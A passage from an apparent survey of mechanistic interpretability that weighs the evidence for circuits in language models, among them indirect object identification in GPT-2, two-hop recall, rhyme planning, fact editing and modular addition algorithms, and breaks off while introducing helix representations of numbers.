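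The evidence for copying itself is good at all three levels. Attention scores and ablation agree on which heads matter, weight analysis and feature pairs agree on what those heads match, and the algorithm correctly predicts behaviour on random tokens. But the full two-head derivation is well supported only in small models, and the exact connections vary between searches, as the Pythia copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues showed. The broader claim about in-context learning holds on the loss-based measure but not on few-shot accuracy.

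### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification is the full name of the name task, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. They attributed this to 26 attention heads in seven classes:

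| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" there |
| Duplicate-token (3) | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction (4) | The second "John" | Produce the same signal using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (4) | "to" | Read that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
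| Name mover (3) | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover (2) | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover (8) | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. They also tested each proposed role separately. For example, name movers should promote the names they attend to. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

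The description also predicted that a second "Mary" would cause errors, since the algorithm relies on finding the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, it was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result is still evidence for the algorithm.

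#### The 87% score and backup heads

The full model's logit for "Mary" exceeded that for "John" by 3.56 on average. When Wang and colleagues replaced the attention heads outside the circuit with their average outputs, the gap shrank by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. The feed-forward layers ran normally throughout, and GPT-2 could not do the task when the researchers removed all but the first of these layers.

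The score is weak evidence that the circuit is complete, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still matched when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. This equals the circuit's earlier 87% score only by coincidence, and here a higher percentage means a worse match.

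Backup heads are one reason for such problems. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5% because other heads compensated. They suggested that GPT-2 learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched off parts of the network. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues later prevented this compensation, the name movers ranked first again.

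#### Failures on ordinary prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran the circuit on a million combinations of prompts and replacement prompts to find the prompts on which it fails worst. The KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is zero if the two are identical, averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, even though these sentences came from the original task. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

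This test is stricter than the original in two ways. It compares probabilities for every token, while the 87% measures only the gap between two names. The replacement prompts could also change the object and place, so ablation disturbed more than the names. The high divergences therefore don't contradict the 87%, but they show that it supports only a narrow claim.

#### One set of heads, different signals

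Patching can show that one head influences another without showing what information passes between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method, ACC++, that looks for this information in each head's query and key matrices. Their product, Ω, breaks up into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ, so the score that determines how much position i attends to position j is

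score(i, j) = hᵢᵀ Ω hⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (hᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · hⱼ)

Each h is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so every combination of a component and a direction makes its own contribution to the head's attention to j. ACC++ removes the most important contributions until the head no longer attends to j, then repeats this for the components that made them. It needs no second prompt and no patching, but its circuits overlap heavily with those found by patching. This overlap is good evidence for the location claims, because the two methods could easily have failed in different ways.

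The signals between components were less uniform. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt and grouped similar ones. In GPT-2 the circuits fell into two clusters according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M they formed smaller clusters that followed the wording of the template. The main difference in GPT-2 was at head 9.9, a name mover:

- In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated description calls "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly".
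- In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so this signal can't identify it. The head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

A language model wrote the descriptions, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals passed a test of whether the description fitted real examples better than random ones. But SAEs have given a similar answer. Wang and colleagues thought the model tracked the position of the repeated name, whereas the SAE analysis in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* found that it tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". In sentences with two names joined by "and", coming before or after "and" is nearly the same as being the first or second item of a pair. Changing the order of the names changes both properties, which probably explains why the original experiments did not separate them.

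Similarly, Franco and colleagues found that a multilingual model used many of the same components for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but that some signals were language-specific.

#### Other models and stages of training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the name task through the training of Pythia models. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in every model size they studied, at about the time the models learned the task. Individual heads later changed roles. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model's performance remained stable.

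To test whether the algorithm changed too, they measured the share of the effect at each step that passed through the expected type of head. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50% and stayed fairly steady after the circuit formed. The share for the last step was above 70%.

The Pythia circuits differ from GPT-2's. GPT-2's negative name movers reduce the logit of the right name, but the corresponding heads in Pythia mostly reduce the logit of the wrong name, which helps with the task. Pythia-160M also has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, though larger versions do. These differences may be why Tigges and colleagues describe the algorithm as broadly the same, while Sun and Toneva, who compared internal representations, found the GPT-2 and Pythia models far apart.

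Even models with the same architecture can need different numbers of heads. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied GPT-2 small and five other models of the same design, which differed from each other only in their random seed. They copied the outputs of selected heads at the last token from a prompt with the opposite answer, and counted how often the model's answer changed to match. GPT-2 small needed three heads to exceed 90%, while each of the other five needed two. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. (The count is far below 26 because it covers only the heads needed to switch the answer at the end, not those that work out which name to copy.)

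They also showed that a small sample can mislead. If the best candidate set falls half a percentage point short of the threshold, researchers who test every set on the same 100 prompts will wrongly conclude 38% of the time that one passed.

Several methods agree on the main heads in GPT-2 small, but these locations don't carry over to other models or, in Pythia, even to later stages of training. The claim about what information these heads carry has changed from absolute position to something closer to order within a pair. The three-step algorithm still holds as an outline. It predicts the effect of a repeated "Mary" and describes most of what happens in Pythia, but it doesn't cover the feed-forward layers, the romantic prompts or the different ways in which GPT-2 identifies the right name.

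### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

A sensible continuation of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" is a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien explained in 2023 how GPT-2 small produces one. Attention heads bring information about the start year to the last position, where neurons in later feed-forward layers raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Each of the neurons they highlighted responds to many start years. The end year at which a neuron switches from lowering logits to raising them shifts with the start year, so together the neurons act like a greater-than comparison.

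The circuit has held up well as a description of which components matter. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's test, its divergence from the full model averaged 2.09 and never exceeded 5.31. Even in the ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models use two kinds of attention head for the task: induction heads, and "successor" heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11".

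Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisits the task with a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained one with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. It then took the most influential features at the last position and measured how each affected the logits for every possible end year as the start year varied. Some looked like general preferences for large numbers, but others were much narrower:

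| Start years that activate the feature | Effect on the end year |
|---|---|
| Most years | Raises years above about 12, and most strongly those above 60, almost regardless of the start year |
| 06 to 14 | Raises years from about 10 to 30 and lowers later ones |
| Only 11 | Raises years around 11 |
| Below 27 | Raises early years and lowers later ones |
| Odd years | Raises even years and lowers odd ones |

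The fourth feature works against the task, and the fifth, a parity feature, has no obvious use in it. In ordinary text, the parity feature responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as at "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case. However, this interpretation is based on reading examples, and for several other features, the examples from ordinary text suggested a different function than the measured effects on the logits did.

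The two methods agree that feed-forward computation at the last position uses the start year to make later years more likely. This agreement is weaker because transcoders describe only feed-forward layers and Goodfire looked only at the last position.

Hanna and colleagues and Goodfire disagree about the algorithm. The neurons look like parts of a comparison, while several of the features look like entries in a lookup table. Both descriptions could be true if many narrow features add up to a comparison, or if the transcoder's bias toward sparse features split a broad pattern into small ranges. Goodfire also chose its features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Goodfire acknowledges that averaging over prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit. The evidence consists of direct contributions to the logits, so it doesn't settle which description better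 predicts the effects of interventions.

### Subject–verb agreement

After "The secretaries near the cars", the verb should be "have" rather than "has". The model has to match the verb to the subject, even when a closer noun differs in number. Tigges and colleagues note that in Pythia this task relies mostly on feed-forward layers and involves little attention-head activity. That makes it suitable for comparing neurons and SAE features as ways of dividing up feed-forward computation.

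Arora and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B with four types of sentence, some of which put a phrase or a relative clause between the subject and the verb. They paired each prompt with one in which the subject was switched between singular and plural. For each way of dividing the model into units, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs, kept the highest-ranked ones, replaced the others with their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They used public SAEs and allowed the SAEs' error terms to count as units.

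Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE features, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices:

- **Which numbers count as neurons.** Earlier work used the output of the feed-forward layer, after the matrix W₂ has mixed the neurons' activations together. Using the activations before that step gave circuits about 100 times smaller.
- **How to estimate effects.** Averaging gradients over several points (integrated gradients) still left neurons somewhat behind SAE features. RelP closed the gap.

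With both changes, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B has at each token position were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. SAE features needed circuits of about the same size. Results from Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters also supported this. When the researchers selected units without the partner prompts, neurons needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives.

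The result weakens one argument for SAEs, that circuits made of neurons must be too large to study, but it doesn't show that neurons are easier to understand. Two hundred neurons are still a lot to interpret by hand, and Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

The location claim is therefore fairly strong: a small set of feed-forward units controls the choice of verb form, whether researchers divide the layer into neurons or features. But both versions used the same sentences and score and left the attention heads running, so they could be wrong in the same way. As for content, the test shows that the selected units carry information about the subject's number, but not that individual neurons and features represent it in the same way. Neither circuit explains the difficult part of the task, which is how the model picks out "secretaries" rather than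 "cars" as the subject, so there is no algorithm to compare yet.

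## Two-step recall and planning ahead

A model that completes the Dallas prompt in two steps has to work out the state and use it without writing it down. When writing a rhyming line, a model may have to choose the rhyming word long before writing it. In both cases, the intermediate result is not in the text when the model uses it, so researchers have to look for it in the activations.

### The Dallas prompt in three models

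Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". After they grouped similar features, the attribution graph contained several routes to the answer:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote saying "Austin".
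- "Capital" features activate features for saying the name of some capital, which also promote "Austin".
- A shortcut leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas".

They then tested the graph in Haiku itself by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its usual value. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made Haiku answer with something other than a capital.

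In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, though features for places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly. The swap is close to an interchange intervention on the state, and a model that relied only on the shortcut would not have changed its answer this way.

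The evidence comes from only one prompt and a few replacements, so we have no success rate across many cities. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They also warn that their intervention method guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so changes in the model's output are better evidence.

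The Gemma-2-2B graph described earlier, from the later replication by Lindsey and colleagues from five organisations, has the same two routes, this time with single-layer transcoders. The evidence for this model is a graph, without a count of successful swaps. The same project reports other graphs that make sense, including one from a small Llama model with features for where a clause ends. The model uses these features to parse "Because the suspect changed the file", and intervening on them changes how it continues the sentence. But many of the project's graphs had missing pieces, and in some, error nodes hid the important part.

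The project also confirmed on GPT-2 that cross-layer transcoders generally get better replacement scores than single-layer ones, though not dramatically. Adding a linear connection to single-layer transcoders made them reproduce the activations more accurately but did not improve their replacement scores, so a more accurate transcoder does not necessarily explain the computation better.

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a transcoder, using RelP to score the model's neurons on 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the groups found in Haiku. They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the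 expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, produced capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, for the general concept of a state, did not change the top answer.

They also tested one neuron across all 50 questions. It responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, and changing its strength switched the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") in most cases. This suggests that the state is available inside the model and that the neuron helps turn it into a capital.

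All three studies support the claim that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step in producing "Austin". Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because all three freeze attention and trace influence through the rest of the computation, and Arora and colleagues knew which groups they were looking for. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two neurons in Arora and colleagues' "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so the division between the "Dallas" and "Texas" steps partly reflects how people sorted the neurons.

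### How many neurons the step needs

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined a similar demonstration by Goodfire. Qwen3-32B correctly solved a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model instead answered "Simba", the character who links the riddle to Scar. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect.

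Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this type and tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the ones they could answer. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

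Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it. Such an experiment therefore identifies one sufficient set of neurons among several. The result is also only weak evidence that the model normally uses Simba as an intermediate step. The replacement activations come from a question whose answer is "Simba", so they may simply make the model more likely to say "Simba". Activations from unrelated two-step questions also removed most of the right answer's lead, which Yavuz takes as a sign that part of the effect is general disruption.

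### Two-hop questions beyond capitals

Researchers call questions like these two-hop questions, and they call the unstated intermediate answer the bridge. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied them in six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without using transcoders or attribution graphs. One of their examples is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", which makes simple shortcuts less likely.

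To find the bridge, they used Patchscopes. They copied the activation at "Imagine" into a separate prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and let the model continue. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as present. This happened in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full question correctly. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last token around layer 17.

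They also stopped the last token from attending to "Imagine" in a window of seven layers and checked whether the output changed. Combining this with two ways of reading the activations, they detected information passing between the two positions in 71–97% of cases. These results fit the order found in the Dallas graphs. Because these methods can fail in different ways from attribution graphs, the results support a two-step algorithm better than another attribution graph would.

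However, Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge in Llama 3 8B as often when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly (46% of questions in each case), even though the model could recall both facts separately. The bridge appeared about three layers later in the failures. They suggested that the second step sometimes starts too late, in layers that no longer hold the necessary fact.

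They tested this by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to process it. This produced the right answer in 32–66% of the failed questions. They counted a question as repaired if any combination of layers worked, so no single fixed patch would do as well. Still, the result shows that the model could often retrieve the missing fact when given more layers.

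### When the order breaks down

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. If a model worked through the hops in order, each bridge should become readable before the final answer. This order appeared for two-hop questions but often failed for longer ones. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge was readable at the subject's position only from layer 5.6.

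Liu and colleagues propose that early feed-forward layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later attention layers select among them. The early signal does not necessarily mean that the model has solved the problem, because some questions have few possible answers, as when the last hop asks for a continent, and a model could guess one from the wording alone. Patchscopes output from early layers is also noisy, although they repeated the analysis with filters. Their results are evidence against a strict hop-by-hop algorithm for longer questions, but they do not weaken the evidence from two-hop questions.

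Training may also determine which algorithm a model uses. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, a 2025 paper on models trained specifically for multi-hop questions, reports that probes and patching both showed the bridges appearing layer by layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) followed a model through training and replaced the bridge's activation with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training the swap usually failed because the model represented the same entity differently in different contexts, so a bridge can be present in a form that later layers cannot use. As the representations became more alike, the model got better at combining facts.

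### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model that writes one token at a time could rhyme by improvising until the end of the line and then picking a word that fits, or by choosing the word first and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to test which method Haiku uses. Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

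"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku came to write "rabbit" at the end of a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound of "grab it", which ended the first line, had activated them. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the second line, through features for comparisons.

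Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led to a different line, ending in "a powerful habit". Lindsey and colleagues also got a line ending in "green" by adding a feature for that word at the line break, but adding it at other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. Haiku usually changed the rest of the line to suit the new ending, for example by describing a meadow before "green". In one poem, injecting "rabbit" led to a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

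The 70% is how often an injected plan controls the line, not how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether Haiku had written the others without planning or the transcoder had missed the plan.

### Rhyme planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, separate two parts of planning. In forward planning, an early representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that lead up to it. Haiku's couplet showed both. Three studies have looked for them in open models:

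| Study | Models | Method | Where an intervention changed the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering with average differences | Last word of the first line in all; line break clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion | Probes and activation patching | Line break only in Gemma 3 27B; last word in the others |
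| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Transcoder features | End of the first line, mainly in the 8- and 14-billion models |

The methods agree well on which token models use when rhyming. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation for lines ending in one sound from that for lines ending in another, and added the difference at a single token. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied activations between individual prompts. Both found that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break, as Haiku does, and that most other models go back to the rhyming word itself.

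In Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break caused as many as 63% of second lines to rhyme with the other prompt's word. The 95% interval was wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break.

In the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break, yet patching that position changed almost nothing. Probes alone would have suggested that all three model families use the mechanism, but patching revealed it in only one.

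Whether the other models plan at all is more disputed. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters. But one of their tests changes the activation of the first line's last word, and so the sound that the second line has to match. A model that improvised would follow that change too. They got better evidence by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to finish what remained. It chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, so the middle of the line was already leading up to the rhyme.

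Hanna and Ameisen found less planning ahead in Qwen3. Steering the rhyme features changed the final sound in about 40% of couplets in the larger models, which rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without steering. But under steering, the model reached the new rhyme as often from its original line as from the line it had written while steered, so the steered line had not made the new rhyme any easier to reach. In their graphs, the model mostly retrieved the sound from earlier text near the end of the second line.

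Both results could be right, because the two tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line's words could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which could hide a small contribution from the second line's words. Small models may prepare slightly for a rhyme without choosing a particular word as early as Haiku does.

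Over shorter distances, Qwen3 does plan backwards, choosing a word to fit one that comes later. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a". Removing those features made it less likely to write "an". Strengthening them in cases where a model had failed to write "an" made the word much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

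### Where facts are stored and where edits work

None of the Dallas experiments shows which weights store the link between Dallas and Texas. Researchers have used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where a model stores a fact. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher adds noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores one activation at a time and records which ones bring "Paris" back. The method often points to feed-forward layers in the first half of the network. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, uses it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B for editing.

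Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether changing the weights of those layers is the best way to change a fact, as it should be if the fact is stored there, and found that it is not. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) summarises the result: where tracing locates a fact predicts almost nothing about where an edit will succeed. Many earlier studies had supported a location by editing it and observing the expected change. Hase and colleagues point out that such a success doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best one, since an edit elsewhere might have worked as well.

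Unstable tracing may be part of the problem. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. But instability cannot explain all of it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In both, causal tracing agreed closely with a gradient method and with switching off feed-forward layers. In one model, LLaDA, these locations also matched the layers where edits worked best (correlation 0.98). In the other, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers. Three methods can therefore agree on where a model recalls a fact even when edits also work in other layers.

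The residual stream offers a simple explanation. Suppose layer 6 adds a vector p for "Paris" at the token "Tower", and layer 20 reads the city from the stream. An editor could change layer 6 so that it adds r, for "Rome", instead. But they could also leave layer 6 alone and make layer 15 add r − p:

p + (r − p) = r

Layer 20 receives "Rome" after either edit. The content claim, that the stream at "Tower" carries the city, is true before and after both edits. The original model's answer did depend on layer 6, but the fact can also be changed at other layers. Tracing measures which activations matter in the existing computation, while editing tests which weight changes can produce a new answer.

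In this example, the two edits are equivalent only if nothing reads the city between layers 6 and 15, and that condition fails for two-hop questions. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on new facts, such as a person's change of citizenship to Japan. The models produced the new facts 97–100% of the time, but were right only about 30% of the time on questions that used one, such as who is head of state of that person's country. Their wrong answers were often for the old country or just "Japan".

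Shi found that the second step uses the country from the middle layers onwards, but fine-tuning mostly changes the computation near the output. At layer 24 of 28 in a Qwen2.5 model, the activation for "the country she is a citizen of" was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. Replacing the phrase's activation in the middle layers with the model's usual representation of the new country raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy.

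The location of an edit can therefore matter even when it doesn't appear to affect the model's answer to a direct question. In Shi's experiments, an editing method that changes early feed-forward layers did move the intermediate representation towards the new fact, and the more it moved, the more the model's two-hop answers improved.

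## Arithmetic, where methods describe different algorithms

Arithmetic is useful for studying algorithms because there are many ways to add two numbers, and researchers can test a small model on every possible sum. They have almost completely explained toy transformers trained only to add. The three prominent accounts of addition in language models are based on different methods and at first seem to describe different algorithms.

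### Modular addition in one-layer transformers

In modular addition, results wrap round at a fixed number n, as hours do on a clock. With n = 12, 7 + 8 gives 3. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one-layer transformers learn to do this. Their explanation, now known as the Clock algorithm, has three steps:

1. **Put each number on a circle.** The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa). The angle per step is w = 2πk/n, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency.
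2. **Add the angles.** The network combines the two points using the identities

   cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

   sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. **Score every possible answer c.** The score is

   cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 7 + 8 with n = 12 and k = 1. Each step is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°:

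cos 450° = (−0.87)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.87) = 0

sin 450° = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 1

This is the point at 90°, which belongs to 3. But 2 and 4 each score 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. A second circle with k = 5 helps because each step is 150°, so 2 and 4 score −0.87 there. When the scores from both circles are added, 3 has a total of 2 and no other number has more than 1.

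Nanda and colleagues found wave patterns of three to eight frequencies in the networks' weights, activations and attention, and supported the explanation with ablations. Later work supports the finding that networks arrange numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found this arrangement. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested the causal role of the wave patterns in models trained on modular addition and subtraction. Keeping only the average feed-forward activation and five wave patterns preserved the models' solution, and good performance depended on those patterns.

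It is less clear which component performs the multiplication in step 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original result as attributing it to attention, while *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) places it in the feed-forward layer.

#### The Pizza algorithm

Similar networks can learn something else. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes transformers that start from the same circles but average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

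average = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle of the sum. The feed-forward layer doubles the angle, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

In the example, the average of 210° and 240° points to 225°. Doubling gives 450°, which is again the position of 3.

Under Clock, the logit of the correct answer doesn't depend on how far apart a and b are, whereas under Pizza it shrinks as they move apart. For example, 7 and 1 are opposite each other on the 30° circle, so their average is the centre, which contains no information about the sum. The network then has to rely on other circles.

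The Pizza algorithm requires only an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, whereas the Clock algorithm requires multiplication. Transformers with fixed, uniform attention tend to learn Pizza and those with ordinary attention tend to learn Clock, but a single network can contain both.

"The Clock and the Pizza" checked the doubling step by listing the feed-forward layer's output for every input, without explaining how the layer does it. "Modular addition without black-boxes" supplied an explanation. Suppose each neuron responds to one preferred angle φ and adds a vector at angle 2φ. For an input at angle θ, the horizontal part of the neurons' total output approximates an integral:

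∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = ⅔ cos 2θ

The layer therefore computes a clean mathematical function, although each neuron, looked at alone, just responds to a range of inputs.

#### Groups, cosets and a common template

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them. The ways to reorder a list form another. An early proposal was that networks handle all groups the same way, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Rotations on a circle are the simplest case. But Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

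For modular addition with n = 12, numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3 form a coset, as do numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 4. The sum 7 + 8 belongs to {0, 3, 6, 9} and to {3, 7, 11}, and only 3 is in both. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that such overlaps identify a single answer if the divisors share no factors and multiply to n.

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza do something similar. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, which they call an approximate coset. The nearest neighbours of 3 are 2 and 4 on the k = 1 circle, and 8 and 10 on the k = 5 circle. Again, only 3 belongs to both groups.

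They proved that first-layer neurons work this way if their weights follow a wave of a single frequency, and that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose a network's frequencies are random and the right answer must have at least an even chance of outscoring every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. Their formula then gives four frequencies for n = 100 and eight for n = 10,000. In networks with one to four layers, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly logarithmically for both prime and composite n.

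*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the shapes of the activations. All pairs of independent positions on a circle form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and the disc of averages in Pizza is a linear projection of that torus.

These results settle part of the dispute. Clock and Pizza share a template, in which several frequencies each narrow down the answer, but they implement it with different operations and produce different logits. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the definition of the algorithm includes. The proofs apply to idealised neurons, and the extension to other groups is still a conjecture, though the coset circuits are consistent with it.

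### Three accounts of addition in language models

The results on modular addition need not carry over to language models. Ordinary sums don't wrap round, and language models learn about numbers from text that also contains dates, prices and page numbers. A network trained on ordinary sums can also learn quite a different method. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on sums of long numbers handled each digit in a separate stream, with different algorithms for different digit positions. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts much of the work on arithmetic in language models into two camps, one that finds an algorithm and one that finds a collection of rules of thumb.

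#### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a line combined with four circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

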